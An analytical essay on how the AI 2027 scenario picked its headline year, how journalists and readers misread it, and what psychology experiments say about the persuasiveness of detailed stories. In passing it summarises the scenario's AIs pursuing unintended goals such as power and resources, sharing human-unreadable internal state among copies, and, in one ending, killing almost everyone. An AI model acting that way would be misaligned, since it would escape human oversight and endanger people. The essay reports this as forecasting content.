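The most likely story might be a bad guide to the future, even if an author could compare every possible story to find it. In an example from the online discussion, each pixel in a picture independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely picture is completely black.

With 1,000 pixels, the all-black picture is about 300 million times as likely as any particular picture with 510 black pixels and 490 white ones. But there are so many pictures of the second kind that nobody would expect to see the all-black one. About 95% of the time, between 480 and 540 of the pixels will be black, so the most likely picture looks very different from a typical one.

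The commenter who gave this example added that the problem remains if neighbouring pixels influence each other, as events in a timeline do. In a scenario, the equivalent of the all-black picture is a story in which nothing surprising happens. Lifland worried that always writing down the most likely thing would produce such a story. Suppose there are ten kinds of upheaval, such as a war or a financial crash, each with an independent 3% chance of happening in any month. The step-by-step story would include no upheavals, but we should expect about ten from April 2025 to December 2027, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000.

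Physicists have the same difficulty with a box of gas, so they predict something they can observe, such as the pressure, rather than the position of every particle. A vast number of different arrangements of particles would produce the same pressure. The commenter suggested treating the future the same way. A forecaster could find the most likely value of a quantity that matters, such as the number of research breakthroughs by a given date. An author could then write a story with that many breakthroughs without claiming that those particular ones are likely.

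Lifland's description of the team's method is fairly close to this. He called it a mixture of choosing what felt most likely at each point and keeping the whole plausible, since the real world will contain many surprises. His example was improvements in how AI systems work. Someone writing month by month might never include one, or might include it very late, because no specific improvement is likely in any given month. If ten possible improvements each have a 1% chance of arriving in a month, there is about a 90% chance that none will arrive that month, but about a 91% chance that at least one will arrive within two years.

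The team assumed that some improvements would come before the superhuman coder and then picked the ones that seemed most likely. In the resulting story, as *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes it, the AI passes its internal state to its future self as a long string of numbers that humans can't read, and its many copies share these strings through a large common database. These details are probably wrong, but leaving out improvements altogether would probably be a more important error.

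### How the grouping decides the answer

That fix lets authors choose what to count, and the choice can change which outcome is "most likely". Lifland made this point using the example of the goals a powerful AI might end up with.

Suppose an author thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will have the goals its developers intended, and a 70% chance that it will have one of ten other goals, each equally likely.

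| How the author groups the outcomes | Intended goals | Other goals | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal separately | 30% | 7% each | The AI has the intended goals |
| Intended against unintended | 30% | 70% together | The AI has unintended goals |

The most likely story has a friendly AI in the first row and one that might kill everybody in the second, even though the author's beliefs are the same in both.

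Lifland said the team first decided that the AI in their scenario would have unintended goals, which they thought was more likely than not, and then picked one of the more likely specific possibilities. In the story, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, for their own sake.

This seems the right order for a story about risk, because readers care much more about whether the AI is on their side than about exactly what it wants. But an author still has some choice in how to group the goals. Kokotajlo's forecast has six categories of goal, plus compromises between them. One category, which he describes as "sorta aligned", is for AIs that keep some of what their developers wanted and lose the rest. An author could reasonably count this as a good outcome or a bad one, and if the probabilities are close, that choice could decide the ending.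 Lifland accepted that the mode isn't well defined for most of the decisions in a scenario, since it depends on how one divides up the possibilities and which earlier events one takes as given.

The most likely date also depends on how time is measured. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one year to two is the same size as the step from two to four, and a lognormal distribution becomes a symmetrical bell curve with its peak at the median. In the single-date illustration, where the median wait is 3.5 years from April 2025, the most likely date is therefore early 2027 on an ordinary scale and late 2028 on a logarithmic one.

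The length of the most likely path through the four-stage project also depends on whether we measure each stage in months or in log time. In months, the most likely combination is four stages of 3.2 months, which makes 12.7 months in total. In log time, it is four stages of 6 months, which makes 24.

Sometimes the mode hardly depends on the scale but is still a poor guide. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make the wait between the two milestones zero. No other exact wait had a comparable probability, so zero was the mode, but their median was about 0.3 years. An author who used the mode would have merged two milestones that the forecasters gave an 85% chance of being separate.

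The median date for an event such as superintelligence avoids these problems, because it doesn't depend on how the wait is measured. If there is an even chance that superintelligence will take more than 3.5 years, there is an even chance that it will take more than 42 months, and the same holds for the logarithm of the wait. But a whole story usually has no median, because stories don't come in order from least to greatest. The possible outcomes of a theft by China, for example, have no such order.

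### Which kind of error matters

An author choosing a date still has to decide what kind of error to avoid. The median is the best choice for keeping the average error small.

Suppose an author names a date earlier than the median. Moving it a month later makes the error a month smaller if the event comes after the new date, and at most a month larger otherwise. The move therefore reduces the average error as long as more than half of the probability lies after the new date. Once the date reaches the median, the chances are even and moving it later no longer helps. If large errors are much worse than small ones, so that the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best choice is the mean.

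For the four-stage project, the average error is about 11 months when the forecast is the median of the total, and only slightly larger, about 12 months, when it is the mode or the mean. Adding up the modes of the separate stages, which can be mistaken for finding the mode of the total, raises the average error to about 20 months.

These are errors in a single date. No similar calculation supports choosing the most likely complete path. That path would be the best choice if a scenario earned a point for getting every detail right and nothing for getting most of them right, but people don't read scenarios that way. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded *AI 2027* mostly on how fast things were moving.

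### What the authors can still claim

Lifland replied that by "mode" he meant only the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive. The commenter's arithmetic doesn't refute this, because the forecast behind Lifland's claim covered the whole wait for that arrival. The claim was fairly narrow, though. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland corrected his preferred model, and its median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The corrected model gave 2027 and 2028 about equal probability.

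The team has also attached the claim to different events. Lifland named the superhuman coder in the discussion, but on AXRP he was talking about AI taking off and automating all human work. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, and that 2027 was the year they considered most likely when they published. All three claims could be true, but each needs its own forecast, because later milestones have less time to happen within 2027.

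The note is still clearer than the original footnote, because it gives the mode of a date without claiming that the story is the most likely one. Others have used "modal" more loosely. *thoughts on ai 2027* says that humans mostly lose control of the Earth in 2028, not late 2027, in its author's "modal timeline", which could mean either his most likely year for that event or his most likely story.

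Kokotajlo had set a more modest standard for the story as a whole in 2021. He tried to write the future that seemed most realistic to him, meaning that he knew of no similarly detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. A story can meet that standard and still be extremely unlikely to come true, and he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his. He wanted any critics who later held this against him to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

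## How readers took the date

Critics of *AI 2027* have faulted its authors more often for the year in the title than for the plot. One round of criticism began in November 2025, when Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". AI Futures Project later quoted the post in its history of his forecasts.

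His forecast had changed, since his median for AGI had been 2028 in April. But he also said that the story had been set earlier than his forecast from the start, and many of those who reacted overlooked this.

### "Officially" postponed

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the scenario's co-creator had postponed it. He described it as a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all". The story has two endings, and the AIs kill almost everyone in only one of them, not until 2030.

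Even Kokotajlo had thought AGI slightly more likely than not to come after 2027, so the word "postponed" wrongly suggests that the authors had expected it that year.

Marcus's point about politics was better supported. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was", and that American policy had relied on a fantasy. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030, so he no longer thought AGI more likely than not to arrive before the term ends in January 2029. Even a policymaker who had read the forecast correctly in April would have had good reason to take notice of that change in November. But Marcus went much further than the new forecast. By Ord's calculation, a Kokotajlo forecast with a 2030 median still gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving within the term.

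Marcus also claimed that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. If the decade ends with 2029, that is barely true. Kokotajlo's median in August had been the end of 2029, and shifting a median by a few months changes the odds by a few percentage points.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, noticed the post too. According to Marcus, he was angry and felt that the authors had "sold [him] a bill of goods". If so, at least one reader with influence over AI policy felt misled by the date. It isn't clear whether Krishnan had taken 2027 as the year the authors expected, or had known about the later medians and objected to their moving again.

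When the scenario came out, Marcus called it a work of fiction and said there was only a very small chance that events would go exactly as described. The authors could agree, because any story so detailed is very unlikely to come true in full. His criticism leaves open whether the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was 2% or 40%, which a government would want to know.

Marketing AI Institute, writing for business readers, was more careful. It reported that the project had originally predicted AGI "could" arrive in two years, and it mentioned Kokotajlo's uncertainty. But it also announced a "new consensus" of around 2030, although Lifland's median that month was 2035. It presented one author's forecast as the whole group's, even though the two men's medians were further apart than at publication.

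The authors had stated their later dates publicly. Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo pointed to the footnote on the scenario's front page and recalled mentioning his slightly longer timelines in several interviews, including his first about the scenario, with the journalist Kevin Roose. Someone who knew the scenario only from its title or a short clip could easily have missed all of these.

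One commenter had urged the group to publicise its changes of forecast anyway. The commenter expected some people to treat any announcement as proof that the authors had backed out and that AI didn't work, but thought that keeping up with the evidence would earn more trust in the long run. Kokotajlo replied that the team was also worried about this. On 22 November the authors added a note about their modes and medians to the front page, but it did not prevent further confusion two months later.

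### The newspapers in January 2026

At the end of December, AI Futures Project published its new timelines model, and several news outlets reported it as a further delay. The group responded with a post about errors in the outlets' coverage. This table lists its complaints.

| Error, according to AI Futures Project | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
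| Comparing the old most likely year with a new median, or with a model run on median inputs | The Guardian, The Independent, Daily Mirror, The Washington Post |
| Presenting a model run with Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | The Guardian, The Independent, Daily Mirror, The Washington Post |

Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), made the most obvious mistake. It opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI has only just automated coding by then, and superintelligence is still eight months away. Inc then reported that the authors were going back on their predictions and that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence in 2034. That date seems to have come from the run with Lifland's settings, so Inc probably also belongs in the last row of the table, although the group didn't list it there.

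The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was much closer to what the authors had written. It described 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding and presented human extinction around 2030 as one possible outcome. It quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, but didn't say how much longer. In covering the new forecast, it compared 2027 with "the 2030s" for coding and gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence.

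Even someone who read the whole article, including the qualification, could therefore have misjudged how much had changed. The Independent reported a delay of "about" three years, but the two dates it gave for superintelligence are about seven years apart. The three-year figure probably came from comparing the new model with the old one, which is a fairer comparison.

The headline made things worse by joining a "doom timeline" to a warning about the "last technology humanity ever builds". The warning came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who was not one of the authors and who told the newspaper he disagreed with their timeline. He had said that AI could be the last technology if nobody worked out how to make it safe, and that it was an open question how far away this was.

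AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called comparing an old mode with a new median "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its website already explained, at the top left, that the model's default display used Lifland's settings, but the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

In the discussion under AI Futures Project's post, the authors said they had written to the contact address of every publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error. A commenter suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors. The authors also mentioned in a footnote that other people had struggled to follow how their views had changed, so the difficulty was evidently not limited to journalists who wanted a dramatic headline.

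### How the comparison exaggerated the delay

The illustrative forecaster described earlier thinks early 2027 is the most likely date for AGI but has a median of late 2028. If this person publishes the most likely date one year and the median the next, without changing their mind, a reporter who compares the two will find a delay of about 20 months.

The same thing happened with the real forecasts, though these did also change. The table follows the group's convention and treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

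| What is compared | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI, in April 2025 and when his median was 2030 | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| His median for AGI, in April 2025 and January 2026 | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| His old most likely year and his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence in the story and in the model with Lifland's settings | December 2027 | 2034 | About 6.5 years |

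Only the top two rows compare the same kind of measure. They differ because a forecaster can add a lot of probability to the 2030s, which moves the median, without moving the peak of the distribution much.

Almost everything differs between the two dates in the bottom row. The earlier date comes from a story built around Kokotajlo's views, and the later one from a single model run with each input set to Lifland's median value. Lifland had expected later dates than Kokotajlo all along, so part of the 6.5-year gap reflects a long-standing disagreement between the two colleagues.

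Mixing most likely years with medians would mislead even more in Lifland's case. His median for AGI moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about 3.5 years, but measured from 2027 it would appear to have slipped by 7.5 years. The error is larger for more lopsided forecasts. A reporter who made the opposite mistake, comparing an old median with a new most likely year, could announce that AGI was coming sooner when the forecaster had not changed their mind.

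Even with the arithmetic corrected, Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years in nine months, and a reader might reasonably trust his next forecast less for that. But he looks far less reliable to a reader who thinks he was confident and then moved by six or seven years than to one who knows he was openly unsure and moved by two and a half.

### Readers who got it right

Some hostile readers described the forecast accurately. A computational physicist who worked through the timelines model's code in mid-2025 thought the model was pretty bad and wrote a critique almost as long as its documentation. But the critique said near the beginning that the story was not any author's median forecast, and that the authors were arguing only that 2027 was plausible. This was right about the medians but slightly understated the claim, since the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year.

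This unusually diligent reader had studied the supplements and corresponded with the authors. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors. Someone reposted a less technical review on a forum, and its writer had inferred from the title that the authors expected a turning point around 2027.

The exact year hardly mattered to other readers. A science blogger, writing in the same month as the newspaper articles, noted that experts had criticised the timeline more than any other part of the scenario, but considered this a small objection. The blogger asked readers to add 20 years and see whether they felt much better. The blogger still thought the time available mattered, because people need it to anticipate problems and work out fixes. A reader like this could learn that a forecast had slipped by three years, or even seven, without dismissing the risk.

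These cases show that people misread the date, but not how often. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first weeks, and a video about it drew millions of views. The authors chose news articles because they contained mistakes, and people who write about a scenario are probably not typical of its readers. A survey could measure how common the misreading was by asking a sample of readers what chance the authors had given AGI of arriving by the end of 2027. An answer between 20% and 50% would be about right. Many answers near 90% would mean that the misreading went well beyond a few newspapers.

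### Thirteen years at a stroke

The title of *AI 2040* led to a different mistake. In *The Good News*, Twyman writes that *AI 2027* "stunned" him into existential dread, so much that he regarded October 2027 as a do-or-die moment for humanity. Some months before *AI 2040* came out, he noticed that the authors' dates had moved past 2030 and began to wonder whether he needed to be so anxious about the next eighteen months. Then he came across the new scenario and concluded that the moment was "not 2027 but 2040", which he counted as a change of thirteen years.

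But 2040 is the date under a treaty to delay superintelligence, and the scenario's date without one is 2030.

Twyman summarised the international deal, the inspections and the pause in training, and wrote that the good future depended on leaders making wise choices. But he still treated the year as a forecast, and looked forward to cures for cancer and ageing in his seventies and eighties instead of by 2030. So a reader can understand that a plan is conditional and still treat its date as unconditional. The earlier title, *AI 2027*, probably made this more likely, because he had learned from it to read a year in this group's titles as the year when everything happens.

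Twyman also believed that the group had revised its forecast "quietly". By then it had published a correction aimed at the press, a note on the scenario's front page and the first of its regular forecast updates. That update, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2026, moved their dates earlier and was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By July, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so Twyman was taking comfort from a supposed postponement while the actual forecasts were moving earlier.

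He didn't allege bad faith. He asked whether the urgency of *AI 2027* had been an accidental "bait and switch" and decided that it hadn't. But his fear had eased for a reason unrelated to evidence about AI, and a plan for avoiding catastrophe was almost certainly not meant to relax its readers.

### 2027 again

When their forecasts returned to 2027 in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title was stronger than their forecasts, since they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but were split on whether TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They also warned that they had written the post quickly and that the modelling might contain errors.

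In April 2025 the authors called 2027 only the most likely single year. Their claim in November 2026 was new: they now thought that a particular milestone, less demanding than AGI as they define it, was more likely than not to arrive in 2027. The words "after all" suggest instead that they had expected 2027, abandoned it and then come back to it. A reader who had mistaken the original date for a confident prediction would have seen only a return to it.

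Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but worried that some people were taking it too far, "treating full superintelligence 2027 as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". The authors' forecasts support his complaint. Superintelligence is a higher milestone than TED-AI, so an author can't consistently give it a higher chance of arriving before 2028. The least confident author gave TED-AI a 35% chance, and so must give superintelligence 35% or less.

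Zvi wrote that there was a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, and used the word both for AI that can take over AI research and for AI that can do all digital work. AI Futures Project reserves it for something well beyond either, so two people could agree that superintelligence might come in 2027 and mean systems of very different power. Zvi also thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would pass a point of no return during 2027, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

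In his most widely repeated remark, Lifland wrote that he was very worried that people might lose control of their future in as little as three months, or within a year. He gave no probability. The Swedish news service Omni quoted the remark in *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* ("New AI report spreads terror") and mentioned losing control of the future in its headline. Some readers online couldn't tell what he was predicting. One asked what people meant by humanity no longer being "in control", and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some use it as a euphemism for extinction while others mean something as mild as gradual disempowerment.

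The timing was equally open to interpretation, since someone could be very worried about either a 10% or an 80% chance of losing control within a year. Commenting on the group's January corrections, a reader had recommended more consistent wording for probabilities, citing intelligence analysts' long-running effort to standardize the meaning of words such as "likely". Readers would have learned much more from a numerical probability than from a range of months.

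Other readers used the scenario as a timetable. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summed up METR's report on Anthropic partly by noting that it put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The comparison is easy to make because the story gives a definite level of progress for each month. But the story ran faster than its authors' medians, so a reader who took it for an average forecast would underestimate how alarming it is to be ahead of it.

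Naam argued that the real tasks AI could handle inside companies were far shorter than the scenario had projected. The scenario was set earlier than its authors' median forecasts, so some shortfall was to be expected if events followed those medians. Only a large gap, or one that also extended to their later forecasts, would count heavily against them, and Naam claimed both. He didn't treat the date as a commitment they had failed to keep, and wrote that the forecasters had done their best before real-world data existed and had often been stunningly accurate.

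At least one enthusiastic layman kept the group's forecast separate from his own. The Random Archivist's *2027* correctly reported that several leading forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He then asked one chatbot to calculate when AI would start building smarter versions of itself, and another to check the calculation. Their forecast was more conservative than his. He still predicted 2027, but told his readers that he was probably wrong.

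## What experiments show about reading one detailed path

Someone who knows that the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027 can still finish *AI 2027* thinking 2027 more likely than before. They could be responding sensibly to a good argument, or any vivid story could have had the same effect. Psychologists have studied the effect of vivid stories since the 1970s, though mostly with texts of only a sentence or two.

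### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Adding a detail to a prediction can only lower its probability or leave it the same. In the illustrative forecast from earlier, AGI arrives by the end of 2027 in 38 of 100 imaginary futures. If China steals a leading model before AGI arrives in 30% of those 38, about 11 futures contain both events. If the company then holds a vote on slowing down in half of those 11, five or six contain all three.

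Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often break the conjunction rule, which is that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Their best-known example is Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Most people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as a more probable description of her than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

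In 1982 the two psychologists also asked 245 students and 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. One group judged an outcome alone, and another judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means.

| Outcome | Added cause | Judges | Outcome alone | With the cause |
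|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The forecasters who read about Poland gave the whole crisis more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the diplomatic break alone. Many of them had used scenarios in their own work, but that experience did not prevent this error.

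Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the statements, so the result can't come from people misreading "suspension of relations" as "suspension without an invasion".

A better objection is that the two groups had different information. An analyst who hadn't thought of Poland might reasonably raise their estimate of a diplomatic break when the detailed version mentioned it. In that case the first group made the mistake, by overlooking a way for the break to happen. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* who had never considered that AI could speed up AI research would have a good reason to expect AGI sooner after learning about it.

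People make the same mistake with both statements in front of them, so forgetting can't explain all of these results. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When they made the man over 55 a different, unrelated person, the error rate fell to 29%. The extra detail was more persuasive when it helped to explain the outcome, as most details in an AI scenario are meant to do.

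Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first estimate is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. A reader of *AI 2027* might make this mistake with dates. Superintelligence by December 2027 seems fairly plausible if AI automates coding in March 2027, and the reader can easily forget to allow for the chance that this doesn't happen by then.

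The paper warns that judging probabilities by building scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. The warning fits delays particularly well, because early AGI usually needs a series of likely steps, while any one of many unlikely delays could make it late.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applied the lesson to futurists. He asked how someone who predicts an arms race with China can know that it will be China. *AI 2027* includes that detail. Its authors could answer that China is the most plausible rival and that they had to choose one, but a reader should still lower the scenario's probability somewhat because of it.

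People make the mistake less often when they count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in a version of the heart attack question, 65% of the students gave the combination a higher figure than the heart attack alone. When they asked how many men out of 100, about 25% did. But counting doesn't always prevent the mistake. In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published a joint study designed to settle a dispute between Hertwig and Kahneman, and people still made the mistake on some of the questions about frequencies.

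### Imagining one outcome

The conjunction experiments compare how likely people judge a story to be with how likely they judge its outcome to be. For an author choosing a date, it matters more whether reading the story makes people think the outcome itself is more likely.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one, and the same was true for Ford. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event made it seem more likely, and they attributed this to the causal links people invented. Carroll thought the reason might simply be that the event had become easier to picture.

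In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found the same effect for personal events, such as being arrested or winning a contest. They also went door to door with information about cable television, telling some householders about its benefits and asking others to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them. This is the most impressive of the early results because people spent their own money, but wanting something more after imagining it is different from thinking a worldwide event more probable.

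Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. They start to see the problem as the hypothesis frames it, and they look for and interpret evidence accordingly. Reading a long scenario sympathetically is probably such a task. A critic who reads it to find mistakes may never accept the premise, even briefly, so the scenario may most affect readers who already trusted its authors.

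Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study led by Steven Sherman, students who imagined catching a made-up disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who only read about it. For most people, automated AI research is hard to picture, more like those symptoms than like an election victory. *AI 2027* makes it easier to picture, with a named company and monthly events, but a reader who still can't picture it may become more sceptical.

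These imagination studies were small, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. The direction of the effect seems better supported than its size. Other researchers have repeated the conjunction experiments far more often. There have been many disputes about the wording of those experiments, but little doubt that the basic effect exists.

### When writers plan step by step

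A scenario's author is affected first, because they spend months imagining the path before anyone else reads it. Research on planning suggests this could make their dates too early, even if they aren't trying to alarm anyone.

In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it could. It took them about 56 days, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. This is a typical case of the planning fallacy.

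The researchers then had other participants think aloud while making predictions. These participants mostly thought about how the work would go, and rarely about past projects or possible problems. When the researchers made people connect their past experience with the present task, the excessive optimism disappeared.

Breaking work into steps can lead people to predict a later finish. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans reported in 2004 that people who listed the parts of a task, such as holiday shopping or formatting a document, predicted that it would take longer than people who considered it as a whole. Listing the parts reminds people of work they would otherwise forget. A step-by-step scenario could therefore make its author's forecast later by revealing neglected steps, or earlier by making the path look smooth. Adding up the most likely length of each step is a separate problem.

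How much of this applies to AI forecasts depends on what causes the bias. Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long someone else would take to finish. Authors outside the AI companies are more like these observers than like the students, since they aren't doing the work and gain nothing when it finishes on time. The planning fallacy is a better reason to doubt an AI company's prediction about its own systems, such as Anthropic's prediction for early 2027.

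An outsider could still fall into the habit of concentrating on the plan. An author who repeatedly asks what happens next is working much as the students did, and may neglect how long comparable past advances took. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly guarded against this by extrapolating past trends, but Kokotajlo's original date of 2027 rested more on his own view of how training AI agents would go.

AI forecasts don't show a consistent bias towards early dates either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. If forecasters underestimated how long AI will take, as students do with their theses, we would expect them mostly to push their dates back. The revisions therefore make it risky to assume that people forecasting a technology err in the same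 direction as students planning their own work. However, they don't show that the new forecasts are right, and the panel was answering survey questions rather than writing stories.

### Adding a second scenario

Imagining a second path doesn't necessarily correct the effect of imagining only one. In a 2000 study, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues had people describe a pessimistic scenario for a task of their own, either alone or along with an optimistic one. The pessimistic scenarios made no difference to when people predicted they would finish. People found them less plausible, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because they disregarded even the plausible ones.

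In the last of the five experiments, people did consider pessimistic scenarios when predicting when someone else would finish a task. The researchers concluded that people disregard such scenarios for their own tasks partly because they want to finish early. Readers of AI scenarios have less of this motive, since most aren't trying to build AGI and many would prefer it to come later. So the disregard for pessimistic scenarios, which seems to count most against publishing a slow story beside a fast one, probably doesn't apply to them, though it might apply to an AI company's employees.

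Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining a second outcome could undo the effect of explaining the first. The second had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. So a believable story set in 2032 should offset the effect of reading a 2027 scenario as well as a story in which AGI never arrives, and better than one in which it arrives in 2100 for no clear reason.

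Asking people to come up with many alternatives can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a nineteenth-century war could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult, and they saw the real outcome as more inevitable than those who listed two. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. Readers don't face that difficulty when an author supplies the alternatives, so the result is mainly a warning about telling readers to think up their own.

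In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. As they considered more possibilities in detail, they raised the probability of each without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for all the possible futures added up to considerably more than 100%. Flexible thinkers, who were usually better forecasters, were more prone to this error.

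A set of AI scenarios could do the same. Someone who reads about AGI in 2027, 2030 and 2035 might find each date more likely than before without finding any other outcome less likely. Dividing 100 points among the three scenarios and "something else" would at least expose the inconsistency. Tetlock's results don't count against using sets of scenarios to find weak points in a plan, because that doesn't require exact probabilities.

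### Experiments with texts about AI

None of the experiments so far closely resembles reading a published AI scenario. Few used a long narrative, the texts rarely came from experts making a serious forecast, and the researchers did not tell readers that the author's median was later than the date in the story. A 71-page scenario takes more commitment to read than a sentence about Poland, and it gives the reader more chances to find something unbelievable.

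Melanie Green and Timothy Brock ran a somewhat closer test in 2000, in which people read a short story about a murder in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to those it implied, including about how common such violence was. But people may become absorbed in a story because they already find it believable, so this comparison alone can't show that absorption changed their minds.

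UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the most direct evidence on the effect of the year itself, an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read a different year, 2026, 2030 or 2060, by which experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions. The fourth received no timeline. Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment but didn't change which policies people wanted.

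According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the timelines also did little to change when people expected the job losses to happen. Only the 2060 timeline raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because it seemed more credible. This doesn't show that 2060 raised worry more than 2026 did, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

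This result weakens both the argument that an early date creates urgency and the fear that people will adopt whatever year they read. However, the participants saw short descriptions in March 2024, when a claim about 2026 may have sounded absurd. A scenario tries to overcome that reaction by explaining how each step could happen, which these descriptions did not do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of stating a year in a short description than about the effect of a detailed scenario.

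Experts' views were also hard to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and gave each of them one of four texts at random. One was a vivid excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay that also pointed to AGI around 2027, and another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" before and after reading. Field found no significant effect on their views.

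Only 87 participants reached the final part, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. Some readers disliked the features that are supposed to make scenarios persuasive. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another thought that nobody with a scientific mind would extend a trend that way. The best-received text was an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that summarised the arguments.

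A pilot study by Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, suggested the opposite. He gave 100 people in the United States one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), the average was 1.88 for a story about gradually losing control of AI and between 1.24 and 1.52 for the other texts, which covered expert opinion, AI goals and an analogy for superintelligence.

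With 25 people per text, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). People spent over four minutes on the survey containing the story and between 1.5 and 3.25 minutes on the others, so any real advantage might come from the story's length rather than its narrative. No group read an unrelated text. Asking people whether a text has just changed their minds probably encourages them to say yes, so it is hard to interpret the finding that 79% reported more concern.

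Larger experiments have used much shorter material. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing people's greater concern about the harms AI causes now. So a few words can change what people worry about, at least for the length of a survey. The experiments did not test whether headlines change the dates people forecast.

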